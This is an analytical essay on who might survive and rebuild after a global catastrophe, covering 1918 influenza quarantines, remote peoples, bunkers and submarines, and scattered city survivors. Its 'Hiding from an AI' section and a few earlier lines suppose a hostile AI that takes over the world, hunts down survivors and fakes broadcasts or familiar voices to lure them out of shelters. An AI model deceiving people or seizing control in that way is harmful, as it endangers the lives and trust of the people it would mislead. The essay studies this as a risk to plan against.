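During the 1918–19 influenza pandemic, American Samoa, with about 8,000 people, held everyone who arrived by ship for five days before letting them ashore. It recorded no influenza deaths, even after the disease arrived in 1920. Western Samoa did not quarantine, and lost 19% to 22% of its people. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 11 territories and found that all four with a strict quarantine delayed the disease or kept it out. Fiji and Tahiti quarantined only passengers who looked ill, and influenza got in.

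The supply ship *Harmony* brought the 1918 influenza to Inuit villages in Labrador. It reached Hebron on 27 October with at least one infected crew member, then went on to Okak. *The 1918 Spanish Flu*, a history of the pandemic in Newfoundland and Labrador, records that 86 of Hebron's 100 residents died, as did 204 of the 263 people at Okak. Palmer, Sattenspiel and Cassidy give a similar death rate for Okak, 78%, but a lower one for Hebron, 68%. The disease also spread from Okak to hunting camps that the ship never visited, including Sillutalik, where 40 of 45 people died.

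Brevig Mission, a village on Alaska's Seward Peninsula, lost 72 of its 80 people within five days of the 1918 influenza reaching the peninsula, according to *Village grave led to virus breakthrough*. Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund (2025), in *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, studied 14 local areas using newspapers, government records and death certificates. Eight of the areas, including Fairbanks, with about 3,500 people, posted armed guards on the trails, let nobody in and avoided the first wave altogether. The Native villages of White Mountain, Elim and Chignik also stayed free of influenza through their own quarantines.

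| Place | How it handled arrivals | Share of people who died |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Held everyone for five days | None recorded |
| Fairbanks, Alaska | Closed the trails for 80 days | None recorded in the first wave |
| New Zealand | No systematic border control | 0.7% |
| Fiji | Let in passengers who looked healthy | 5% |
| Nome, Alaska | Ended its quarantine after three days | 8.5% |
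| Tahiti | Let in passengers who looked healthy | 19% |
| Western Samoa | No quarantine | 19–22% |
| Hebron, Labrador | Received a supply ship | 68–86% |
| Okak, Labrador | Received the same supply ship | 78% |
| Brevig Mission, Alaska | Not recorded | 90% |

Quarantine explains who caught influenza much better than how many of those infected died. New Zealand had no systematic border control and lost less than 1% of its population, while Western Samoa lost about 20%.

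### Why some villages lost nearly everyone

One reason is that people in remote places had been exposed to fewer diseases. In Alaska, Native and non-Native people lived in equally remote places, with the same climate and similar access to care, yet Alaska Natives died at eight times the rate of the others. OsloMet's *New research sheds light on mortality rate disparities in Alaska* reports that Svenn-Erik Mamelund and Lisa Sattenspiel favour prior immunity as the explanation. Most non-Native Alaskans had grown up elsewhere, often in cities, where they had caught earlier kinds of influenza and gained some immunity. The ages of the dead support this. In cities, the pandemic was known for killing young adults, but among Alaska Natives it killed many old people too, presumably because they had no immunity from earlier outbreaks. However, the two populations also differed in other ways. The newcomers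 were mostly men in their twenties to forties, and over half of them left for the winter.

The Pacific islands show a similar pattern. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) examines later influenza epidemics on these islands. Influenza infected many people but killed very few in American Samoa and New Caledonia, which had regular colonial traffic. On the far more isolated islands of Niue, Rotuma, Jaliut and Yule, later epidemics killed more than 3% of the population. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. Death rates fell the longer a society had been in peaceful contact with outsiders.

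Lack of immunity also meant that nearly everyone fell ill at once. When all the adults in a family are sick, nobody is left to nurse them, fetch water, hunt or keep the fire going. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* attributes the danger of measles on isolated islands, where it killed up to a quarter of the population, to this problem. In Labrador, a seven-year-old girl named Martha Joshua lived alone for five weeks on hard bread and melted snow after her whole family died. Some of the victims may have died of cold, thirst or hunger rather than influenza, but the records don't distinguish between these causes.

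Greenland is a counterexample. Ice and winter storms kept ships away, so influenza arrived a year late, in the summer of 1919. In the Egedesminde district, people who had come to greet a post ship carried the virus home, and almost everyone fell ill. Yet *The 1919–21 influenza pandemic in Greenland* (Ingholt, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that only 5.2% of Greenland's population died, ranging from 0.1% to 11% by area. A remote population without much immunity can therefore fall ill together and still mostly survive. The season may have helped, since a sick household can go without a fire more easily in July than in November, but this is a guess. Diet, housing and earlier outbreaks could also account for some of the difference.

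Deaths on this scale can break up a community even when some of its members survive. At Okak, influenza killed every adult man, and the 59 survivors burned the houses and furniture and moved to other villages. In some isolated Alaskan villages, only school-aged children survived, according to *CD8+ T cell landscape in Indigenous and non-Indigenous people*. Shanks notes in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases* that leaders died at a much higher rate than other people in the Samoan epidemic. Populations often recover their numbers after an epidemic, but Okak's survivors had other villages to move to, and after an AI catastrophe the neighbouring villages might be empty too.

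### When isolation holds

Distance alone protected almost nobody from the 1918 influenza. McLeod and colleagues could identify only one area in the South Pacific that it did not reach by 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. The Alaskan towns that escaped the first wave had sled roads, trails and railways linking them to infected places. They escaped because they had warning, closed themselves off before the disease arrived and stayed closed. They were also lucky that a lack of snow that autumn made travel difficult.

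Officials in Nome quarantined the passengers from the season's last steamship but released them after three days because none had symptoms. Influenza then killed 334 people. Infected people can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel ill, so Nome's three days were apparently too short to catch most cases, though American Samoa's five were long enough. *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, concludes that most attempts at maritime quarantine failed because either the virus was already inside or people without symptoms brought it in.

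An engineered disease that caused no symptoms for a month would get through a five-day quarantine. To keep it out, a community would have to admit nobody for as long as the disease was circulating. It could stay closed only as long as it could go without outside supplies such as salt, seed and medicine, which might be two years for one village but three months for another that runs short of food. Air travel has also made it harder to close early. By 2009, commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

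Uncontacted peoples need no warning because they already keep strangers out. The Sentinelese, who live alone on an Indian island about the size of Manhattan, have fired arrows at visitors for well over a century. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami struck their island, a coast guard helicopter crew saw no sign that it had harmed them. But few uncontacted groups live on islands. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil seem to meet other uncontacted people regularly, and some groups raid nearby villages, so a disease could reach these groups without any outsider entering the forest.

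Remoteness also gives little protection against anyone who is searching. Matsés people in Peru describe uncontacted relatives who hide their tracks with leaves and sticks when they hear someone coming. Brazilian officials have far fewer resources than an AI in control of the world would have, yet they find such groups from the air, or from footprints, gardens and abandoned shelters. Gunmen hired by ranchers also found the Akuntsu in Brazil, and by 1995 had killed all but seven of them.

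The 1918 death rates, such as Okak's 78%, are a poor guide to how many people an engineered disease would kill in a remote community it reached. Remote villages suffered more than cities in 1918 because city dwellers had some immunity. If the pathogen were new to everyone, city dwellers would lose that advantage, while remote villages would still be less likely to catch it.

Familiar diseases could be the greater danger afterwards. If the valley stays closed throughout the pandemic and urban survivors then arrive with influenza or measles, these diseases might kill many of the people the engineered one missed, since residents would have had little past exposure. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* argues that medical treatment and food can keep deaths after contact low if outsiders provide both for long enough, but starving urban survivors could provide neither.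 The danger should fade with time because small, scattered populations cannot keep most such diseases circulating. If people stayed apart for several years, many of the old infections could disappear. Residents would do best to delay contact, even though they might eventually need the newcomers' skills.

### What they can do and what they lack

Subsistence communities already have most of the skills that urban survivors would have to learn quickly. Survival International describes Mashco Piro families who build temporary huts on riverbanks in summer to fish and collect turtle eggs. Before contact, the Matsés cleared gardens in the forest, left them to grow over and planted new ones elsewhere. Other groups make pottery, set traps or build large communal houses. People who live far from a hospital also know how to help at a birth, but more mothers and babies die without surgery or antibiotics.

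Much of this knowledge applies only to a particular place. Knowing where turtles nest on an Amazonian river would not help someone find food in a Himalayan valley. The skills would keep a community alive where it was, but would be less useful if heat, soot or an AI's factories forced it to move. They would also be hard to pass on to distant survivors, who would need to learn about different plants, animals and seasons.

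The skill these communities most often lack is making metal. People who use steel axes may not know how to find ore, build a furnace or judge when the iron is ready. Few of these communities could make an engine, a pump or an antibiotic either. Skills vary enormously among smallholders, though. One village may have a smith who reshapes scrap, a nurse and several people who have worked in factories, while another has none of them. Reshaping scrap would meet much of the need for metal at first, because a collapse would leave far more steel than a small population could use. Small isolated groups can also lose techniques, so some of today's skills may not last.

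The ancestors of many uncontacted groups met rubber tappers, ranchers or missionaries and moved deeper into the forest to escape them. Some Brazilian anthropologists call these groups refugees in their own land. Their present way of life is partly a response to the last few centuries, so it does not show how people lived before farming or how survivors of a collapse would live.

### Would they want to rebuild industry?

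Some of the people most likely to survive might not want to rebuild industry, though estimates of recovery often assume that survivors would if they could. Wamaxuá Awá, who first had contact with outsiders in 2009, told Survival International that he would tell Awá still in the forest, "There's nothing in the outside for you." An official in Brazil's department for uncontacted peoples calls their isolation a political decision.

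This evidence is weaker than it looks. Survival International campaigns for these peoples' right to be left alone, so it publishes testimonies from people who want the same thing. More importantly, groups that refuse contact don't necessarily refuse technology. Uncontacted groups avoid outsiders because outsiders have brought them disease and violence, but most still pick up metal tools when they can. If the outsiders were gone, these groups might well want more steel, but they might still not want mines, factories and the kind of government that usually comes with them.

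The objection also applies to only a small part of this population. Smallholders outnumber uncontacted people by thousands to one, and many of them buy phones, send their children to school and move to cities. If many smallholders survived, some would probably want electricity back. People's wishes could also change over the centuries that industrialisation might take.

The objection still changes how to read an estimate of recovery, because two communities can have the same chance of industrialising for different reasons. Suppose one community has a 60% chance of becoming able to industrialise and, if able, a 50% chance of wanting to. Its chance of industrialising is then 30%. Another community might also have a 30% chance because it would certainly want industry but would probably never manage it. A store of technical manuals might help the second community a great deal and the first only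 a little.

The word "recovery" fits some of these communities badly because they never had industry to lose. If their members are healthy and live as they choose, it would be odd to say that they had failed to recover. Industry could still matter for humanity's long-term prospects, since people without it cannot deflect an asteroid or make a vaccine, and their descendants would remain exposed to dangers that an industrial society might prevent. But the survivors would have to weigh that protection against the harm that industrial technology had just caused everyone else.

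## People in bunkers, submarines and other shelters

Existing shelters have room for more than ten million people, but few could keep anyone alive for more than a year without new supplies. They are also better suited to war than to rebuilding, because governments and companies built them to protect citizens, officials or customers during an attack and expected a working country to be there afterwards.

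### What exists today

Most shelter places are in public shelters in Switzerland and Finland. Beckstead reported that Switzerland had 300,000 communal shelters, with room for its 7.6 million people at the time and a million more, and that they held four and a half months of food and basic fuel. A 1978 law requires new residential buildings to have a shelter that can withstand a 12-megaton explosion 700 metres away, although builders can pay a fee instead. In 2026, JLW Newsletter reported 370,000 Swiss shelters with places for 114% of the population. *The four pillars*, an essay on defence against engineered pathogens, reports that everyone in Finland also has access to a shelter.

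The two countries have about 0.2% of the world's people, or roughly 15 million. If they all survived, that would be almost twenty times the 800,000 survivors in Rodriguez's most severe case. But they would have to reach the shelters in time and be able to leave within months.

At least nine governments have command bunkers for officials and military staff. The American ones include Cheyenne Mountain and Mount Weather, and much about them is secret. Beckstead doubts that everyone with a place would get inside before nuclear missiles arrived. He also found that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food.

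By 2010 the American company Radius Engineering had built 1,100 private shelters, and it estimated that 10,000 people had access to one. It advertised models that would protect 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years. Its competitor Vivos, which promised a year's food, had received 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by 2012. These figures come from the sellers and are well over a decade old.

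Submarine crews are some of the best-protected people. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, count 130 to 150 active nuclear-powered submarines and guess that 35 to 70 are on patrol at any time. With a little over 100 people on each, roughly 4,000 to 8,000 people would be on patrol. These submarines can make oxygen and fresh water, but the longest known time underwater is about three months, and crews have to restock with food.

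Antarctic research stations keep small crews through the winter, when ships cannot reach them and flights are rare. The crews must have enough food and fuel to last until spring, so they could survive a pandemic that began and ended in those months. After that they would need a ship or plane to take them somewhere they could farm.

| Shelter | Places | Time without supplies | Likely occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
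| Swiss public shelters | Over 8 million | About 4.5 months | People of all ages and trades |
| Government command bunkers | Mostly secret | Usually a year at most | Officials, military staff and technicians |
| Private shelters | From 8 to 1,000 per site | Six months to five years, according to sellers | Paying customers and their families |
| Nuclear submarines | Usually 100 to 155 each | About three months | Young sailors, mostly men |
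| Antarctic winter stations | Small crews | One winter | Scientists, technicians and support staff |

Whether these groups could raise children depends heavily on how many women of childbearing age they include. The US Navy selected 50 women for its Ohio-class missile submarines in 2016, but Turchin and Green point out that each submarine has two crews, so only a few women would be on board at once. If a crew of 155 included five women and each had a child every two years, the group would have two or three births a year. With 75 women, it would have 37 or 38. Mount Weather began as an all-male facility, and many senior officials are past the age of having children. Vivos planned to store sperm and eggs, which would add genetic variety, but women would still have to carry the pregnancies, and using frozen eggs requires trained medical staff.

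The Swiss shelters would have the best mix of people, including children, nurses, mechanics and some farmers. A submarine crew could run a nuclear reactor but might include nobody who had ever grown a crop.

### Do purpose-built refuges add anything?

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, argued that a refuge might save humanity if a disaster otherwise left slightly too few people to continue. The likelihood of such a disaster depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If everyone were equally vulnerable, a disaster slightly worse than one that killed most people would kill everyone, so very few disasters would leave only a handful of survivors. If some people are much harder to kill because of their health, stores or location, the number of survivors falls more gradually as disasters get worse, which makes a small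 group of survivors more likely.

Hanson models the gradual case as 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where D is the number of deaths, S is the severity of the disaster and T is the population. The number of survivors is T²/(S + T). A disaster whose severity equals the population kills half of it. To reduce eight billion people to 100, the severity would have to be about 80 million times the population. At that extreme, halving the number of people needed for humanity to continue lets it survive a disaster twice as severe, so a refuge that saved even a few dozen people might prevent extinction.

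The formula extrapolates a pattern in war deaths far beyond any past war, and AI catastrophes need not follow it. A pandemic might come close to the gradual case, since isolation protects some people much better than others. An AI that took over the Earth's whole surface would be closer to the other extreme, because distance and stored supplies would only delay the deaths.

Beckstead replies that a refuge helps only if its occupants survive and can then do something for recovery that nobody else can. He finds few disasters that meet both conditions. If one person in 10,000 survived, 800,000 people would be left, and a refuge of 150 would increase that by about 0.02%. The survivors outside would include farmers and hunters, and after most disasters they would have nearly all the world's houses, mines and grain stores. Only an engineered pandemic or cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting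 radiation, could plausibly leave the people in a refuge as the sole survivors, and he doubts that either would.

Turchin and Green think he underestimates both dangers. Someone might release several engineered pathogens at once, for example, or contaminate large areas by bombing nuclear power stations. They also argue that a refuge could help in less severe disasters by giving scattered survivors somewhere to gather.

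Beckstead partly accepts this last point. People in a refuge might be the only group with food, tools and useful skills in one place, and they would already know how to work together. This concession is bigger than one would expect from the 0.02% figure, because Europe's 75,000 urban survivors would start with about one person per 130 square kilometres, and a skilled farmer among them could teach nobody until they met someone. But the 5,000 farmers in the valley are already together, so a refuge would add most if the disaster had also reached villages like theirs.

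### Who should be inside?

Hanson would fill a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they use. He argues that a hundred people cannot run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break down, and much of what they read in books would be useless. They might have to forage until there were enough of them to farm, and return to industry much later. He estimates that humanity could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years, which he considers a small delay compared with extinction.

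Beckstead objects that many foragers and subsistence farmers would probably survive without a refuge. He also suggests that Europe may have industrialised because of an unusual scientific culture. If so, people from industrial societies might be more likely to rebuild industry than people who had never wanted it. Foragers also cannot practise their skills underground, so Hanson suggests rotating them in from a protected region where they forage all the time. But their local knowledge might be of little use around a refuge in another country.

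In *Existential Risks* (2014), the philosopher Karim Jebari proposes almost the opposite mix. He wants about 150 people aged 18 to 40 in each refuge, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. The government would draft most of them at random, as it does jurors, and replace them every year or so. A small permanent staff would include engineers, doctors, psychologists and people who can grow food indoors. The occupants would come out with solar panels, small factories and manuals, because Jebari thinks survivors would struggle to industrialise again without easily extracted coal and oil.

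For 150 people on their own, Hanson's choice seems safer. A random draft in a rich country might produce two or three farmers, probably used to tractors. Solar panels would help for years, but such a small group could not make new ones. If many thousands of people survived elsewhere, Jebari's engineers and manuals would be more useful, because there would be enough people to put them to use and the villages could supply the farming skills.

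### Living cut off from the surface

Jebari wants people inside the refuge at all times, so that nobody arriving after the alarm can bring in a disease that has spread unnoticed. He would also quarantine each new group for at least a few weeks.

Rotating the occupants could still let a disease in. Suppose a disease spreads unnoticed for three months, and infected people show no sign of it during quarantine. A refuge that replaces everyone on one day a year has about a one-in-four chance of doing so during those three months, while one that admits a few people every month will almost certainly admit some in that time. Long stays and a single annual changeover would be safer, but would make it harder to find willing occupants.

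Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, recommend refuges that are completely independent of the Earth's surface. These might be underground, underwater or in space. They would need no outside air or farmland, so neither the disaster nor desperate people could easily reach them. Food is one of the main difficulties. Stored food takes up room. Growing plants improves the air but may tie the refuge to the surface. Making food chemically uses less energy than growing it, but the food may be less pleasant to eat.

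Chemical food production looks more suitable for a country than for a refuge. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) calculates that feeding the United States without farming would take about 16% of its natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion in industrial plant. That is around $1,600 per person, which is affordable, but a chemical works can't be made small enough to fit in a refuge's kitchen. An underground plant would also need its own gas supply, and a pipeline would end the independence that Baum and colleagues want refuges to have.

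Turchin and Green favour converting old submarines, which could avoid most of the building work. An Ohio-class submarine carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tonnes each, and replacing them with supplies would make room for 1,416 tonnes. That would last the crew of 155 five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. A cheaper first step would be to put more women, seeds, books and survival equipment on submarines still in military service.

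They concede that more people would survive on land in most disasters, and estimate a 1% to 10% chance that submarines would save humanity, depending on the event. They also note that a submarine can go only about five years without an overhaul in port. Storing more food than that would therefore help little unless the crew could also maintain the submarine.

### How shelters fail

The air goes bad first if the ventilation stops. An adult at rest breathes out roughly 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. In a sealed room with 10 cubic metres of air per person, the gas would reach 3% after about 15 hours, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness, though oxygen would still be above 17%. *CBR Threat Protection* (2020), an American government guide, says a safe room avoids this problem if it draws in filtered air from outside. Pumping in enough air to raise the pressure slightly also stops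 contaminated air from leaking in. Submarines remove carbon dioxide with chemicals, and would need many tonnes of them to stay down for years.

Water is less of a problem as long as there is power. Submarines distil seawater, and Jebari suggests building underground refuges over an aquifer that surface contamination cannot reach, though a shelter with a deep well still depends on its pump.

Dry food takes up little room. Turchin and Green say that 600 grams of dry rice provides about 2,100 kilocalories. If each person ate that much a day, 150 people would need about 33 tonnes a year, a little more than one large lorry can carry. Twenty years' worth would weigh about 660 tonnes. People could not stay healthy on rice alone, and much of it might spoil, but shelters probably hold only a year's food because their builders chose that amount, not because they lacked room.

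Spare parts are harder to plan for than food. A shelter with ten years' food might still fail because a pump needed a part nobody had thought to store. In storage, rubber seals also go brittle, metal corrodes and batteries lose their charge. Turchin and Green suggest carrying metal 3D printers, but those need maintenance and metal powder too.

Biosphere 2 is the best-known attempt to make a small group self-sufficient in a sealed building. Eight people lived in the glass complex in Arizona from 1991 to 1993, growing their own food. The builders had designed it to supply both food and air, but according to Jebari, the residents had to live on restricted calories and the oxygen level fell substantially. Jebari also reports that they suffered from depression, factions and failures of communication.

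Biosphere 2 is weaker evidence about conflict, because hunger and low oxygen probably made the quarrels worse. On the other hand, the eight people had volunteered, knew when they would leave and could get help from outside. Submarine crews seem to cope well with confinement, and Turchin and Green know of no cases of mass psychosis. But navies select sailors carefully and usually replace them after about three months. A crew that had probably lost their families and didn't know when they could go home would be under far more strain.

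Jebari recommends gardens, exercise, plenty of space and useful work. He also wants to use the first years of rotation to learn which rules prevent conflict. This seems sensible, but people who can go home at the end of the year may behave differently from people who cannot.

### Keeping out engineered diseases

Much of the recent work on shelters is about disease. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines three threats to the United States: a fast-spreading lethal disease, a disease that infects much of the population before anyone shows symptoms, and a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. Good masks and cleaner indoor air might be enough against the first. For the third, Patel and colleagues propose shelters with filtered, pressurised air, and fully enclosed suits for going outside. They think such defences are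 plausible, but they assume that the government acts quickly and the public cooperates. Their main recommendation is to build and test prototypes.

Many researchers worry about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could infect people, animals and plants and survive in soil and dust. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, an essay by someone developing such shelters, describes a plastic bubble inside a garage or barn, with a fan pushing air through several filters in a row. Materials, equipment and supplies would cost about $7,700 per person for a group of six.

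The filters would have to stop almost every bacterium. Four people might use close to 100,000 cubic metres of air in a year. The designer assumes that each cubic metre contains ten million bacteria, so about a trillion would reach the filters. To keep the chance of even one getting through to 1% or less, the filters could let in only one in 100 trillion. Tests at Los Alamos, an American nuclear laboratory, found that filters in series let through about one particle in a trillion on average, and one in ten billion at worst. At those rates, roughly one bacterium would enter during the year on average, or 100 in the worst case. The designer expects extra filters to close the gap, which is reasonable in theory but still needs testing.

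Commenters on *Last line of defense*, another essay about the design, warn that if the battery controls broke, the fan would stop, the pressure would drop and bacteria could enter through a tiny hole. One also doubts that anyone could test the shelter thoroughly, because its occupants bring in so many bacteria that bacteria from outside would be hard to spot. The designer answers that air would leak outwards as long as the fan ran, and that backup power would keep it running. This seems a good answer to pinholes but a less convincing one to years of wear. Going outside would be riskier still, because the best suits cut exposure only about 50,000-fold.

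A shelter against an ordinary engineered virus could be much simpler, but it might be harder to build enough of them. *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience* (Ng, Scott et al., 2025) estimates that supplying the world's critical infrastructure with improvised air filters would take about five years from the start of a severe pandemic, though developed regions could do it within a year. If an AI released a pandemic without warning, most of the world would probably have to rely on the filters it already had.

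### Coming out

Someone who opened the door too early might infect the whole shelter. Jebari expects the occupants to want to look for their relatives, perhaps because of incomplete or distorted news. He suggests a temporary lock that closes automatically at a sign of global catastrophe, such as a stock market crash, or a rule that the door opens only after a majority vote. But a temporary lock would eventually open, and in a shelter of 150 people, 76 frightened occupants could outvote the doctors.

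Waiting until the food runs out would be just as dangerous. If the stores last two years and the first harvest comes eight months after people leave, they have to leave by the sixteenth month, or sooner to keep a reserve in case the crop fails. They would also have to leave in the right season, because a group that left in October might have to get through the winter before planting.

After leaving their shelters, survivors would need land to farm. Jebari wants refuges far from cities but close to good soil, fresh water and a mild climate, and he admits that such places are rarely remote. Turchin and Green would give each submarine an uninhabited island with stores and farmland. Without fertiliser, fuel or experience, survivors would need far more land than modern farmers do to grow the same amount of food. Jebari's indoor gardens would give them some practice, but not with drought, weeds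 or draught animals.

Jehn (2026), who studies global catastrophes, thinks private refuges and self-sufficient communes are a poor bet. Their owners have to choose a site before they know which catastrophe will happen. Simple, local infrastructure helps if power and supplies fail, for instance, while a large industrial base is more useful in a pandemic or a sunlight reduction. Isolation also cuts people off from medicine. Even New Zealand, which does well in many studies of resilience, makes none of the ingredients for its ten most-used drugs. Jehn says that people who isolate themselves will only "starve slightly later", and recommends building up regional trade and cooperation instead.

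This is good advice for a disaster that leaves most people alive. If nearly everyone in the region died, there would be nobody to trade with, and delaying starvation until the first harvest could be an advantage. Jehn's point about medicine still holds, since no shelter could make insulin, and anyone who depended on it would die soon after the supply ran out.

### Hiding from an AI

Most plans for shelters assume that the danger will pass or that outsiders will not know where to look. Beckstead considers a runaway AI too powerful for any refuge to withstand, and Turchin and Green think the same of a malicious superintelligence. Turchin and Green also describe a weaker threat that submarines might survive, in which an intelligent computer virus makes the world's robots attack people. The attacks would stop once the robots ran out of power and replacement parts. A submarine in a remote part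 of the ocean might outlast them, but a crew with three months' food would need the robots to fail within about that time.

An AI that could read government and company files would know about most existing shelters. Swiss ones are in ordinary buildings, Vivos advertised one in Indiana, and secret sites usually become known eventually. The American government hid a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier resort until a journalist exposed it in 1992. Jebari wants his refuge's location to be a state secret, but it would take in 150 new occupants a year. After a decade, 1,500 people would have lived there, and the AI could find it if just one of them had talked about it online.

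Even a shelter missing from every record would give off heat. A person produces about 100 watts, so 150 people living on stored food would produce 15 kilowatts. If they grew all their food under lamps, and 1% of the electricity ended up as energy in the food, the lamps would need about 1.5 megawatts, practically all of which would become heat. Baum and colleagues suggest carrying waste heat away through pipes, groundwater or ice. This would keep the occupants cool, but warm groundwater might be detected where it reached the surface. People who wanted to hide for a long time would therefore do better to store food than to grow it, even though they would eventually run out.

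Submarines have a great advantage in avoiding detection because the ocean absorbs their heat and they can move. Their crews would still be exposed whenever they came into port for food, and the drones that hunt down submariners in *AI 2027* could wait for them there.

People in a shelter could listen to the radio without giving much away, but transmitting would reveal where they were. They could not safely ask another group whether the danger was over, so they would have to trust what they heard. Unlike a virus, an AI could fake a government broadcast or the voice of someone they knew, and announce that the attack had ended to get them to come out.

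## Scattered survivors of cities and towns

Someone who survives an AI catastrophe in a city might have ten days' food within reach, or more than they could eat in a lifetime, depending mainly on how many other people are still alive. One person in 10,000 would be alive after the pandemic in the example, while almost everyone would be alive just after a shutdown of power and transport.

### How long the food lasts

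Full Fact's *Is the UK's food supply hanging in the balance?* cites 2012 government figures that British grocery companies' warehouses held enough food for about ten days at normal demand. The figures exclude fresh produce and some smaller retailers, and most people have a little more food at home. If half the population died, the warehouse stock would last twenty days. If one person in 10,000 survived, it would last about 270 years, so the survivors' problem would be spoilage.

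Countries hold far more food than their shops do. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* estimates that stored crops could feed the whole United States for 21 to 22 months if farming stopped in September, just before the maize and soya harvests, and for almost 70 months if it stopped in December. Americans would have to live on 2,100 kilocalories a day, waste much less, and eat the grain that now goes to animals and fuel. Their chickens, pigs and cattle could provide another 165 days of food in theory, but only about 44 after waste and spoilage.

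Most other countries store much less per person, and somebody still has to move the food. Palin studied American cities for the research organisation CNA and found that transport is the main obstacle to feeding people in the first two to four weeks after a disaster. After a shutdown, New Yorkers could starve even though the country had nearly two years' food, because most of it would be in silos in the Midwest.

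Rodriguez has given two different estimates of how long the world's supplies would last if half of humanity died. In her written analysis, she estimated that they would support the remaining four billion people for several months to a year. A year later she told 80,000 Hours that supermarket food and grain would last less than a week, or perhaps a couple of weeks. The longer estimate looks sounder for the world as a whole. A commenter on the written analysis put world food stocks at about six months' supply at the end of the year and three just before the northern harvest, which would last half as many people about six months to a year. The shorter estimate is probably closer to how long the food within walking distance would last people in a city.

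### Water, disease and winter

Water runs out before food. Rodriguez expects power cuts within 4 to 24 hours in some places, although a robust hydroelectric plant might run unattended for years. Without power, pumps stop, and taps keep running only where gravity feeds them. Toilets stop flushing, and a million people start taking water from the river that receives their sewage.

Rodriguez lists simple ways to make water safer in a draft on rebuilding, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and now considers outdated. People can boil it, leave it in clear bottles in the sun, or pour it through a bucket of charcoal, sand and gravel. But boiling takes fuel, sunlight works poorly in a northern winter, and viruses can pass through a homemade filter. People with severe diarrhoea often die of dehydration, which a drink of clean water, sugar and salt can prevent. These methods would save many lives after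 a shutdown but probably wouldn't prevent large epidemics in crowded cities. After a pandemic, the hundred survivors in a city of a million could drink bottled water for years.

Rodriguez estimates that medicines keep for one to ten years, so a few survivors could rely on pharmacy stocks for some time. Insulin is an exception because it needs refrigeration, and someone with type 1 diabetes might die within months even with a fully stocked pharmacy nearby.

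Some people would die in the first week because they were alone. In the example of 75,000 survivors across Europe, about one in twenty, or 3,700, would be under five. Each of their parents would have had a one-in-10,000 chance of surviving, so almost none of these children would have anyone to feed them. Many frail old people would also die without someone to care for them, as would some healthy adults who broke a leg or had appendicitis.

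Winter would be hardest in modern flats, where the heating needs electricity and there is no chimney. After a pandemic, survivors could move to a house with a stove and take coats, blankets and firewood from their neighbours' homes, but after a shutdown the neighbours would still be using those things. People who burned charcoal or furniture indoors would risk carbon monoxide poisoning.

### Fighting over what is left

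People generally cooperate after disasters, and looting is much rarer than films suggest. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez described the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where about a third of the people died and 90% of the buildings burned or collapsed. Trains were running again on about the second day, and phones and water pumps were working within a few days, though the rest of Japan was still there to help.

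Rodriguez doubts that people would cooperate as well if they expected no help and faced starvation. She thinks that if civilisation collapsed after half of humanity died, armed groups would seize supplies and kill their competitors or let them starve, until the remaining supplies were enough for everyone left. Fighting would then make little sense and mostly stop.

Several commenters thought this too optimistic. People also fight for revenge or power, and a well-fed group might attack its neighbours because it feared they would attack first. Another commenter worried that survivors would live by scavenging. In some post-Soviet countries, selling a factory for scrap paid better than running it, and survivors might similarly find it easier to use guns to control a warehouse than to produce anything.

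Peaceful sharing could also fail if there was far too little food. Suppose a region has ten million people and enough stored food to feed one million until the next harvest, ten months away. If everyone takes an equal share, the food runs out after a month and nearly everyone starves. Some people would realise this early and try to keep others away from the stores.

After a pandemic as lethal as the one in the example, a hundred people in a city built for a million would have little reason to fight over food. Fear of infection would be more likely to keep them apart.

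### The first planting

About 8.4 million people worked in farming in the European Union in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Decline in EU agricultural jobs highlights sweeping reliance on automation*. That was 3.9% of the workforce, down from 5.2% in 2013. The share varies widely by country. Eurostat put it at 20.9% in Romania and 16.6% in Bulgaria in 2020. Most of these people are used to farming with tractors and with bought seed and fertiliser.

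After a shutdown, there would be far too few farm workers. Rodriguez estimates that farmers using good preindustrial methods could each feed themselves and five others. At that rate, the European Union's roughly 450 million people would need 75 million farm workers, nine times as many as there are now, and most of the new workers would have to learn in their first season. The date would also matter a great deal. If supplies stopped in July, people could cut the ripening grain by hand, but if they stopped in November, the next large harvest would be eight months away.

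The 75,000 survivors of a pandemic would need only 12,500 farm workers, and their stores would give them years to learn to farm. Rodriguez, following the writer Lewis Dartnell, calls this time the grace period. If farmers made up the same share of the survivors as they do of the European Union's population, there would be about 1,400 of them. Finding one would be hard, because if the survivors were spread evenly, each would have about nine others within 20 kilometres, and about a one-in-six chance that at least one of those was a farmer.

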